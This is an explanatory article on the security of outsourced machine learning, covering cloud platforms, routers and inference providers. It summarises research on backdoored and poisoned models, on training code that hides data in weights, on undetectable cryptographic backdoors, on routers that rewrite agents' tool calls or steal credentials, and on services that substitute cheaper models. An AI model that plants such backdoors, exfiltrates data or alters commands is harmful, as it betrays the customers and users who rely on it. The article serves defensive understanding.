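# The security of outsourced machine learning: cloud platforms, intermediaries and shared libraries

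## What a customer hands over when it outsources machine learning

Outsourced machine learning is the practice of paying another company to train, store, run or relay a machine-learning model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using examples. Training and running large models takes specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and staff who know how to use them. Many organisations have little of either, and cloud companies sell both. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this business as "machine-learning-as-a-service", in which customers train a model on the provider's platform, fine-tune one (train an existing model further on their own examples) or query a ready-made one, and typically pay by the query. Customers put their data,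 and often the model itself, on machines they cannot inspect.

Outsourcing machine learning changes the customer's attack surface, the points at which an attacker could enter a system, extract data from it or change what it does. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, places those points on the system's boundary, and outsourcing changes that boundary. A company that trains a model in its own server room has to defend that room. Once it rents a platform, it also depends on the platform's login system, storage and staff accounts, and on any other software that shares the machines.

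An intermediary is a company or service that trains, stores, runs or relays a machine-learning model on a customer's behalf. It does this work on its own machines and routinely handles the customer's data. A shared library is a software package that many organisations install and run inside their own systems. It has whatever access the customer's program has, but its developers normally never see the data. If an attacker inserts hostile code into an update, however, that code runs inside the customer's systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the OpenAI software kit and LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, as examples of shared libraries, and notes that agent frameworks (software that lets a language model take actions) depend on dozens of them.

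Software that forwards queries to models can be either a shared library or an intermediary, depending on who runs it. An organisation that installs LiteLLM, a widely used package of this kind, and runs it in-house is using a shared library, while one that sends its queries to a copy somebody else operates is using an intermediary.

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines a targeted attack as one that singles out an organisation because the attacker has a specific interest in it or has been paid to attack it. An untargeted attack is aimed at as many devices, services or users as possible, whoever they belong to.

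### The kinds of intermediary

A training platform takes in data and instructions and produces a trained model. A model host stores a customer's finished model and answers queries sent to it. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of application programming interface (API, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). Training APIs are for building a model, and prediction APIs are for getting answers from one.

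An inference provider also runs models and sells the answers by the query, but the model usually belongs to the provider or to a third company, so the customer never holds the weights. A router, also called a gateway, forwards each of a customer's queries to one of several providers. Developers use routers to manage keys, cut costs, switch to a second provider when the first fails, and hide the differences between providers behind one address, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). A GPU cloud rents out machines, and the customer installs nearly everything that runs on them.

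One company often plays several of these roles. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026 list fine-tuning of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, hosting for the tuned model, and a gateway for traffic between AI agents. They also list models from Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek that customers can query through the same platform. A customer that uses all of these services has a single supplier, whose failure could expose the training data and live traffic at once.

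### An insurer's data, from training to a live answer

Tarnside Mutual, an invented insurer, wants software to sort incoming claims and draft replies. It copies ten years of claim letters, which contain names, injuries and bank details, into storage on a training platform. Google Cloud, like other large providers, encrypts customers' data by default, but an ordinary training job has to compute on the decrypted letters, so the platform's machines must be able to read them. Tarnside also gives the job a credential so that it can fetch the files. A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder act as a given user or program. The platform could then copy the letters, and so could anyone who broke into the platform or stole the credential.

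During training the platform also holds Tarnside's code, the starting model and the new weights as they form. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*, warned that an untrusted cloud platform could manipulate either the training set or the network at this stage. They tested a crude version of this by adding 2,100 noisy images, equal to 3% of the original number, to a standard collection of handwritten digits and training a small image-recognition network on it. The network then misread a noisy 0 as an 8, while overall accuracy fell by 1.3%, compared with 1.8% when they corrupted existing images instead. A customer that checks a delivered model only for accuracy could easily miss a drop of that size. The network was tiny and its errors were random, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much a skilled attacker could do to a modern model.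 An attacker who controls the training might try to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on an input the attacker knows. The platform could also stop the job or refuse to release the weights.

Tarnside leaves the finished model on the platform, which becomes its model host. The host could copy the weights, replace them or delete them. Deletion need not be malicious. Google Cloud shut down an older service, AI Platform Prediction, on 7 April 2025 and deleted all the models and deployments on it, a little over two years after announcing that the service would end. The host also handles every incoming claim letter and every outgoing answer, and logging can create a second copy of them. From September 2019, Google Cloud let customers of AI Platform Prediction save a sample of queries and answers to BigQuery, its database product. Even when the host is honest, the query address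 is part of the attack surface. Zhao and colleagues survey attacks in which an outsider sends a model many chosen queries and trains a working imitation on the answers.

Tarnside's engineers prefer a free image model for photographs of damaged cars, and they install it on GPU servers rented from a cloud provider. The provider has no business reason to look at prompts or photographs, but it controls the physical machine and usually the hypervisor, the program that divides one machine among several customers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) describes hardware enclaves that keep even the operating system and the hypervisor from reading what runs inside them. Without an enclave, whoever controls the hypervisor can in principle read or change anything Tarnside's software has in memory.

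A claimant writes to Tarnside about a cracked windscreen. Tarnside's hosted model classifies the message as a small claim, and the firm's software uses a commercial language model to draft a reply and, if the claim qualifies, order the payment. The model orders the payment through a tool call, a structured instruction that it returns and Tarnside's software carries out. Tarnside sends the request through a router so that it can change models freely, and Xie and colleagues describe how such a router handles requests. Tarnside's software presents a credential that the router issued. The router checks it, picks an account with a model provider from a pool it manages, replaces Tarnside's credential with that account's, and forwards the request. It relays the answer as it arrives and records how many tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) the exchange used.

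Encryption does not stop the router from reading Tarnside's traffic. Transport layer security, the usual protection for internet traffic, covers each connection separately. The router ends the encrypted connection from Tarnside and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read the prompt, the reply and the payment order as plain text. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, add that no provider enforces an end-to-end cryptographic check between the customer and the model. Tarnside therefore has no proof that the payment order it receives is the one the model wrote, and a dishonest or hijacked router could change the account number. The possible harm is even greater for firms whose AI agents write software, because the returned instructions can include commands that run on a developer's machine with the developer's own permissions.

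A router also makes changes that customers want, such as converting one provider's format into another's, reusing a stored answer or switching to a backup model (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*). These changes make misconduct harder to recognise, and when several intermediaries handle one request, the customer may not be able to tell which of them caused a bad answer. An intermediary that only reads conversations is harder to detect than one that alters them. A relay can store every conversation and still return correct answers, so testing the answers cannot show whether it does.

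The prompt finally reaches the inference provider, which must be able to read it to produce a reply and may keep the exchange afterwards. On one of its discounted services, Google Cloud retains the state of each interaction for seven days so that later requests can build on it. A provider can also cut the customer off. The same November 2026 notes introduce a label that lets resellers and applications with many users attribute a policy violation to one end user. The label is meant to help prevent enforcement against an entire Google Cloud project, the container in which a customer keeps related resources. Without such a label, one abusive claimant could put Tarnside's whole service at risk.

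Security practitioners sort harms by whether they affect confidentiality (who can read something), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether it is there when needed). In Tarnside's case, these categories apply to the five roles as follows.

| Intermediary | What it holds | Confidentiality: could read | Integrity: could alter | Availability: could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training platform | Training data, code, new weights, credentials for the data store | Claimants' records and the new model | Examples, settings or weights, including by planting a backdoor | The training run or the finished weights |
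| Model host | Weights, queries, answers, any logs | The model and what people send to it | The weights or a single answer | The live service or the stored model |
| Rented GPU cloud | Disks, memory and network connections of the rented machines | Whatever is unencrypted on them | Software, weights and data on them | The machines |
| Router | Prompts, answers, tool calls, credentials for model providers | Both directions of each exchange, with any secrets in it | The prompt, the choice of model, the answer, tool calls, reported usage | Access to all the providers behind it |
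| Inference provider | Prompts, answers, account records, sometimes stored conversations | What users ask and are told | The model used, its settings, the answer | Access for one user or for the whole account |

The table shows what a party in each position could do, not what any given company does. It also applies to an outsider who takes over the intermediary, since that person would have the same position.

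### Tenants, permissions and the division of duties

Tarnside is usually one of several customers, or tenants, whose work runs on the same provider's machines and is kept apart mainly by software. Khalid and colleagues treated this as a separate danger, because even if the provider is trustworthy, another tenant might steal the trained network or interfere with its training.

Credentials carry a similar risk, because a service will generally accept a valid one from whoever presents it. They can also leak by accident. Wu and colleagues cite a LiteLLM vulnerability to show that relay software could expose the credentials it manages even when its operator intends to forward requests correctly. In a smaller example, Google Cloud recorded a fix on 16 November 2026 that stopped its code-repair tool CodeMender from sending users' default Google tokens to non-Google addresses.

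Access permissions limit the damage a stolen credential can do. They define which user or program may do what to which resource, and Google manages them through Identity and Access Management (IAM). A thief whose stolen credential can only query Tarnside's model can run up a bill and perhaps imitate the model, but if the credential can also open the training store, the thief gets the claim letters too. Permissions matter just as much for service agents, the accounts Google creates to let its services act on a customer's resources.

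Cloud providers divide security work with their customers, an arrangement called shared responsibility. In Google Cloud's version, the customer does most of the work when it rents basic computing and less when it uses a development platform, while the provider does most of it for finished software. The provider is always responsible for the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer for its data and access policies. Under this arrangement, Tarnside has the most to do when it rents a GPU cloud and the least when it uses a ready-made model.

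Google Cloud undertakes to secure its machine-learning platform, the data centres and the network, and to monitor the platform for incidents. The customer must manage access to its own data and services, secure the applications it runs and monitor them for incidents. Some duties are shared. Google supplies ready-made software environments and issues new versions when someone finds a vulnerability, but customers must make sure that their services use the new version. If Tarnside keeps running last year's environment, Tarnside is responsible for any flaw that Google has already fixed in a newer version.

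Google Cloud concedes that responsibilities under the scheme are hard to define when an incident happens and, citing an industry report by the Cloud Security Alliance, that most cloud breaches come directly from misconfiguration. Under what it calls "shared fate", it supplies secure starting configurations and more guidance. The point about misconfiguration is fair, but the provider chooses the default settings, and a customer that accepts a default that grants too much access has, on paper, failed to manage its access policies. The customer also cannot make up for a failure in the provider's half, because it has no access to that half.

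### From Prediction API to Agent Platform

Google has renamed its machine-learning service several times, so research on broadly the same line of products uses different names. In March 2012 Google was promoting the Prediction API, which let developers train their own predictive models for jobs such as spotting spam, according to Google Cloud's *Using the updated Google Prediction API in App Engine applications* (2012). Google shut it down on 30 April 2018, and the notice on Google Cloud's *Google Prediction API* software package directed users to Cloud Machine Learning Engine (Cloud ML Engine). That service had been in public testing since 29 September 2016 and open for general use since 8 March 2017.

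*Expanding Google Cloud AI to make it easier for developers* (Sheth, 2019) announced AI Platform, which absorbed Cloud ML Engine, on 10 April 2019. *Google Cloud unveils Vertex AI, one platform, every ML tool you need* (Wiley, 2021) introduced Vertex AI on 18 May 2021 as a single platform for Google Cloud's machine-learning services. AI Platform's training and prediction services ran alongside Vertex AI for almost four years, until Google shut them down in April 2025.

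Vertex AI is no longer the current name either. Google launched its successor, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, on 22 April 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026) wrote that Google would now deliver all Vertex AI services only through the new platform. The release notes of 23 November 2026 use the new name. The old name remains in the documentation, where Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* still had an entry dated 21 September 2026.

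## When the intermediary itself is dishonest

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied how much a dishonest trainer could hide from a customer who tests the finished model before accepting it. They named Google's Cloud Machine Learning Engine, then a new product, and services from Microsoft and Amazon as places where customers could send their training, but did not accuse any of the three companies of wrongdoing.

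### A network that passes its tests

In this scenario, the customer chooses the number and size of the network's layers and sends this design to the trainer with the training data. The trainer sends back the weights. The customer then measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, which contains examples the trainer never saw, and rejects the model if it scores below an agreed level. A dishonest trainer wants the model to pass this test but misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a sticker in a certain place. A separate network could detect the trigger, but the customer would notice the extra parts, so the trainer has to find weights for the customer's own design that achieve both aims.

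Gu and colleagues found such weights by corrupting the training set. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, labelled them with the wrong answer they wanted, and trained on the originals and copies together. Their first trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained 90 networks, one for every way of misreading one digit as another. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean images, which read 99.5% of digits correctly. On images with the bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9% of the time. In a variant where the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, the attack still worked when the altered copies made up only 10% of the training images.

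The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and a network that finds the signs and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger, a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
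|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square sticker | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb sticker | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower sticker | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They concluded that the backdoored networks would pass validation. That is fair if the customer checks only the average, but the bomb network had lost 12 points on clean speed-limit signs, so a customer who checked each kind of sign separately would have had good reason to reject it.

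Retraining a model does not necessarily remove its backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor that made it misread US signs at random when a sticker was present, and retrained its last layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network that had started without a backdoor. On signs with the sticker, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network. They could widen this gap by strengthening a few groups of neurons that fired only when the sticker was there. One such version fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker, but also to 68.3% on clean ones.

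Defenders could also look for those neurons as a clue. Researchers later built detectors for such traces, and others built backdoors that left fewer of them.

### Training code that carries the data out

A dishonest supplier may want the customer's data more than control of its model. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studied this kind of theft under conditions that ought to protect the customer. The attacker writes the training code but never sees it run. The code runs on a trustworthy platform with no outside connection, and the platform erases everything afterwards except the model. Song and colleagues had in mind Algorithmia, an online marketplace that let customers run other developers' training programs on their own data and could cut those programs off from the internet.

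Since only the model gets out, the code has to hide the data in the model. Their simplest method uses the low-order bits of the weights. Each weight in their experiments was a 32-bit number, and a model works almost as well when the last bits are wrong. The code trains an ordinary model, compresses and encrypts part of the training data, and writes the result over those bits. Anyone who later obtains the weights and has the key can read the data back. On a collection of newsgroup posts, Song and colleagues used 22 bits of each of 2.6 million weights and stored 70% of the training text. The model scored 80.60%, compared with 80.58% for a model without hidden data.

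A customer could destroy this hidden copy by rounding the weights, which would reduce accuracy only slightly, for the same reason that the attack does. Rounding would not stop another of their methods, which adds a term to the training objective that pushes each weight to be positive or negative according to one bit of the secret. To someone skimming the code, the term looks like regularisation, a routine way to stop a model fitting its examples too closely. In a network that classified faces by gender, this method stored 25 photographs from the training set with an average error of 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, without reducing accuracy.

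Keeping the weights private does not prevent the leak either. Training code often adds artificial examples to the customer's data, because variety tends to improve a model. Malicious code can add meaningless images whose labels encode the secret, and a large network will memorise them. The attacker later generates the same images, submits them as ordinary queries and reads the secret from the answers. Song and colleagues used this method to recover 17 recognisable faces from a classifier that revealed one bit per answer. They needed 170,000 artificial images, three times as many as the real ones, and accuracy dropped by half a percentage point. A customer who monitors its traffic might notice so many strange queries.

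If Tarnside, the invented insurer, trained its claims model with such code and then let outsiders use the model, it could unknowingly expose its claimants' letters. The code could come from a compromised shared library as well as from a contractor.

### The bank and the loan classifier

Neither of these papers proved that a customer could not find the tampering. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) set out to prove this using cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

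In their example, a bank pays an invented company called Snoogle to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret way to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. It sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which few digits to change, perhaps the last ones of the requested amount. The bank's spot checks miss the scheme because an application with exactly those digits almost never turns up by chance.

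Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a classifier and also produces a secret key. The second takes any input *x* and the key and returns a nearby input *x′* that the classifier labels the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from one that honest training would have produced. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, *n*. For every such test *A*, an honest classifier *h* and a backdoored one *h̃*, the difference

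|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]|

has to shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², or any other fixed power of 1/*n*. In other words, the test does hardly better than a coin toss. The definition comes in two strengths. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Under white-box undetectability, the tester gets the whole model, including every weight, and the training data too.

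Their black-box construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that message. Snoogle treats each application as a message followed by some unimportant digits. It adds a small checking circuit to the classifier, containing only the public key. If the unimportant digits are a valid signature of the rest of the application, the circuit approves the loan. Otherwise the original classifier decides. To clean a customer's profile, Snoogle signs the application with the secret key and tells the customer to use the signature as the unimportant digits.

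The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Collecting applications that Snoogle has already cleaned does not help, because a signature on one message is useless for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

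The construction needs room for a signature in the input's unimportant digits, which is easy to find in a photograph and much harder to find in a short form. Its checking circuit is also visible in the weights, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, consider it easy to discover by inspection. But a model host's customers can only query the model, so they cannot inspect its weights.

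Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to make such a backdoor survive further training. Any network can be rebuilt at a similar size, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change its weights. A customer who tried to fine-tune the rebuilt network would notice that training had no effect.

### Changing only the random numbers

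The white-box result is more surprising, because Snoogle can use the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and change nothing except the random numbers. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer, and its verdict on an input *x* is

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

The trainer draws the vectors *gᵢ* and the offsets *bᵢ* once, at random, and training sets only the output weights *wᵢ*. An honest trainer draws each *gᵢ* from a distribution that is Gaussian (a bell curve) in every direction. Snoogle picks a secret vector *k* and draws each *gᵢ* from a different distribution, in which the product *gᵢ*·*k* always falls close to a whole number plus one half.

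Suppose a customer of Snoogle's adds *k* to an application. This shifts the input to every cosine by about half a turn, and cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*). Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. This happens whatever the output weights are, so Snoogle doesn't need to tamper with the training itself.

The bank would struggle to notice that the *gᵢ* are not ordinary Gaussian vectors. They bunch into evenly spaced bands along the secret direction, a distribution researchers call "Gaussian pancakes", but they look normal in every other direction, and with many dimensions there are too many directions to try. Telling the two distributions apart is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient method for doing so could also be used on a quantum computer to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points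 in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. New encryption standards rely on the same belief, so a reliable test for this backdoor would also give the bank a way to attack that encryption.

Even a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the right program on the right data would not help unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. However, this backdoor is easy to steal. The difference between an altered application and its original is *k*, so anyone who sees both can alter any other application.

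Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, checked whether the construction needs special cryptographic tools. They built it with numpy and scipy, two free packages that most scientific programmers already use, which showed that an attacker would not need to be a cryptographer to write the code. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models in weights or behaviour. However, a handful of tests cannot confirm that no efficient test could tell the models apart, and Collins and colleagues did not try to reproduce the argument from lattices.

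### How far the proofs reach

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. The signature construction supports this well for a customer who can only query the model. If the customer holds the weights, the theorems cover only random Fourier features and one other simple network with a single hidden layer, and the second result rests on a different assumption. Commercial image and language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them. The theorems do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor in such a model from a person who has its weights, and they are not evidence that any company has tried.

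A more awkward objection is that the backdoor may give the attacker little advantage. Many ordinary networks have adversarial examples, inputs that a small change causes the network to misread, and anyone can search for them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper never compared its backdoor with what an outsider could do. For the Fourier-features construction, they report, an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than Snoogle can with it. If so, the bank's real mistake was using that kind of network, and Snoogle's key adds little to the danger.

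Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor without this weakness. It works in deep networks, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish a backdoored network from one without the backdoor. Whoever holds the key can change any input greatly while barely changing the network's output, which could let a forbidden image pass as a permitted one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such changes efficiently. The method requires a first layer of random numbers that training never alters, later layers that respond to changes within fixed limits, and inputs that are whole numbers. Digital images already consist of whole numbers, but few commercial networks leave their first layer untrained.

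In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attacked the kinds of image classifiers that people download. Their attack makes a faint, structured change to the final layers of a trained network and hides it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger succeeded between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a customer who could compare the network with an honest copy would probably notice the larger losses.

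Their proof compares the backdoored network with a clean network with the same sort of noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that honest suppliers do not add such noise, so the comparison is with a model nobody would normally publish. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy version gives the same answers as the original and contains no backdoor, so a fair detector should not reject it. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on the checker. A public repository that has to accept any harmless model cannot reject one for containing noise, but a customer who can insist on weights without added noise can do so, provided they can recognise the noise.

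Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two kinds of image. Five defences failed to remove the attack without ruining the model. The researchers conjecture that nobody can detect it efficiently, but they have no proof.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer might try to make a suspect model safe without first checking whether it has been tampered with. The 2022 paper suggested adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers, so that the noise would mask a small, precise alteration to the input. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration, so an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger alteration. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that an attacker who cares about one particular input can corrupt the model's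 answers for all nearby inputs. The average is then wrong too, and overall accuracy hardly suffers.

Their own proposal is to query the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. They explain it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at some limit as a clock does, and is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y* safely, the user chooses a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Each of the three answers is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final one is right more often than not. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never has to work out which inputs the program gets wrong.

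The same idea works on a model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove this when the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defence needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor. It does depend on the labels following such a pattern, and they show that no method of this kind can work for every possible pattern of data. A credit score might be close to a linear function of an applicant's figures, but the correct label of a photograph is surely not a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

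### Backdoors in language models

Language models are harder to backdoor this way because text has no low-order digits in which to hide a signature. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, instead hide the signature with steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking text. They hide the backdoor itself with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it started as. The resulting backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, which the 2022 paper had left as an open problem.

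The backdoor stays hidden only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models too, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would give it away. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that suppliers might want to do so to protect trade secrets and training data. However, known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for a real network, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Eggen and colleagues mention another approach, by Draguns and colleagues, that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the usual design for language models. Nobody can efficiently trigger that backdoor without the key, even with access to the weights, but an inspector might still see that something is there.

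None of this work proves that a supplier could hide a backdoor from a thorough inspection of an ordinary commercial language model, but most customers of an inference provider cannot inspect the weights anyway.

### Routers that rewrite commands

Once a model is in use, an intermediary can take the cruder approach of changing the answers on their way to the customer. A router can do this easily because it handles each exchange as plain text. Routers can also be chained together. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, repeats an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a reseller, which uses an aggregator, which uses the router OpenRouter, which passes the query to the company running the model. All four can read and change everything, but the developer has chosen only the reseller.

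The most valuable thing for a malicious router to change is a tool call, such as Tarnside's payment order. Suppose a coding agent asks a model how to install a program, and the model returns a command with a download address. The router can replace only the address with the attacker's, or replace the name of a software package with a similar name that the attacker has registered. The instruction is still in the right format, so the agent's software has no basis for rejecting it. Liu and colleagues sent such altered instructions to four widely used agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of them checked whether the instruction matched what the model had written, and they had no way to do so because providers do not sign their answers. A permission prompt might still have stopped the command from running.

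To find out whether real routers do this, Liu and colleagues tested 428 of them. They bought access to 28 from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sealed test environment, gave it realistic tasks and carried out every command that came back, while watching for suspicious network connections and file changes. They also passed Amazon cloud credentials through the routers as bait.

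Nine routers, one paid and eight free, replaced a command or a package with one under an attacker's control. Seventeen of the free routers led to someone using the planted Amazon credentials, and one led to the theft of less than $50 from a planted cryptocurrency wallet. It is not always clear who along the route used the bait, because a free router may itself pass queries through other routers.

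The sample could contain more than nine malicious routers. One of the nine did nothing malicious for its first 50 requests. Another altered commands only when the user had turned off confirmation prompts and was working on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go. A short test would have missed both, and Liu and colleagues may have missed others that act only under conditions their tasks never met. They would also have missed a router that only copies credentials and sells them much later.

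The sample provides very little evidence about large commercial routers. According to Crosley, most of it came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers, and the study did not cover services for large companies. Liu and colleagues count Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service as routers in the technical sense, and these services could read and alter traffic in the same way. But a well-known company with contracts and a reputation to lose has different incentives from an anonymous seller, and the study did not measure how such companies behave. The evidence is thin even for the kind of paid routers it did cover. If the 28 paid routers had been a random sample, finding one bad router would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

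### Providers that serve a different model

An inference provider or router can also cheat customers by charging for an expensive model and running a cheaper one. The customer gets plausible answers either way. Asking the model for its name proves little, since whoever controls the connection can edit the question or the reply.

A better test sends the same questions to the suspect service and to the model's official one, and compares the scores. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at the German information security centre CISPA, applied this test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. According to a summary by the blogger gogoduck912, a service selling "Gemini-2.5-flash" scored 37% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while Google's real model scored 83.82%. The study covered only 17 services, chosen because they were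 among the most cited in scientific papers. They appeared in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted at leading AI conferences, so some published findings about well-known models may really be about other models.

A customer can detect a gap of 47 points within a few dozen questions, but a careful provider would be much harder to catch cheating. If the substitute scored only two points below the real model, the customer would need to ask each service more than 5,000 questions to be reasonably sure of the difference by the usual statistical standards. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, much as the router with the 50-request delay worked normally while it was likely to be under test.

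A low score does not prove fraud, either. A provider may have changed a setting, shortened long prompts or switched to a backup during an outage. The test shows that the service differs from the official one, but the customer has to find out why.

### Honest intermediaries in the wrong hands

An outsider who breaks into an honest intermediary could also carry out nearly every attack in this section. An intruder who controls the random numbers on a training platform could plant the Fourier-features backdoor while the platform's staff ran the correct program on the correct data. An intruder on a router could rewrite commands while the router's owner believed it was forwarding them unchanged. The customer's contract with the company and trust in it would not protect against these attacks.

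Liu and colleagues tested how easily a router whose owner isn't malicious could end up in this position. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included several people's Codex sessions, which whoever held the key could read. They also set up decoy relays with known flaws or weak passwords on 20 web domains and 20 other internet addresses. The decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and some of the intruders began sending other people's queries through them.

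About two billion tokens and 99 credentials passed through the decoys. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions from people who had presumably never heard of the relays. In 401 of these sessions, the user had turned off approval prompts for commands. Anyone in control of a relay, whether its owner or an intruder, could have altered a command in those sessions and had it run without the user's approval.

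## How Google's platform infrastructure decides its customers' security

Design mistakes in a platform can also expose its customers, even if the platform is honest and no intruder has taken it over. Between November 2024 and July 2026, security researchers reported a series of such mistakes in Vertex AI and in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots. Nearly all of them involved infrastructure that customers depend on but do not run, and in some cases cannot see.

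### The parts that Google runs

Vertex AI does much of a customer's work outside the customer's own project, in a Google-owned project that Google calls a tenant project. *Pickle in the Middle*, one of three reports on Vertex AI by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how Google uses tenant projects to hold the clusters, containers and accounts that the service needs. A container is a program bundled with the files it depends on, and a cluster is a group of machines that runs containers. Each container starts from an image, a stored copy of the program and its files. Google keeps its own images for Vertex AI in repositories that ordinary customer accounts cannot open.

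Programs in Google Cloud act through service accounts, which are accounts for software instead of people. Google's service agents are one kind of service account. A program gets its credentials from the metadata service, an address that code can reach from inside a Google machine. The service issues a token for the account the machine runs under. It cannot distinguish the customer's program from an attacker's code, so anyone who can run code on the machine can act as its account. Nearly every attack the researchers demonstrated included this step.

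Google Cloud stores files in buckets. Each bucket's name must be unique across all of Google Cloud, so a customer cannot use a name that another customer has already taken.

Suppose Tarnside has trained its claims model in-house and wants Vertex AI to host it. The model passes through these parts as follows.

1. An engineer at Tarnside runs an upload command from Google's software development kit (SDK) for Python. The SDK is a shared library, so it runs on Tarnside's own computers.
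2. The SDK copies the model file into a staging bucket, which should belong to Tarnside, and registers the model in the Model Registry, Vertex AI's catalogue of models.
3. Vertex AI's service agent reads the file from the bucket.
4. When the engineer deploys the model, Google starts a serving container in the tenant project and loads the model into it.
5. The container answers queries, running under an account that Google manages.

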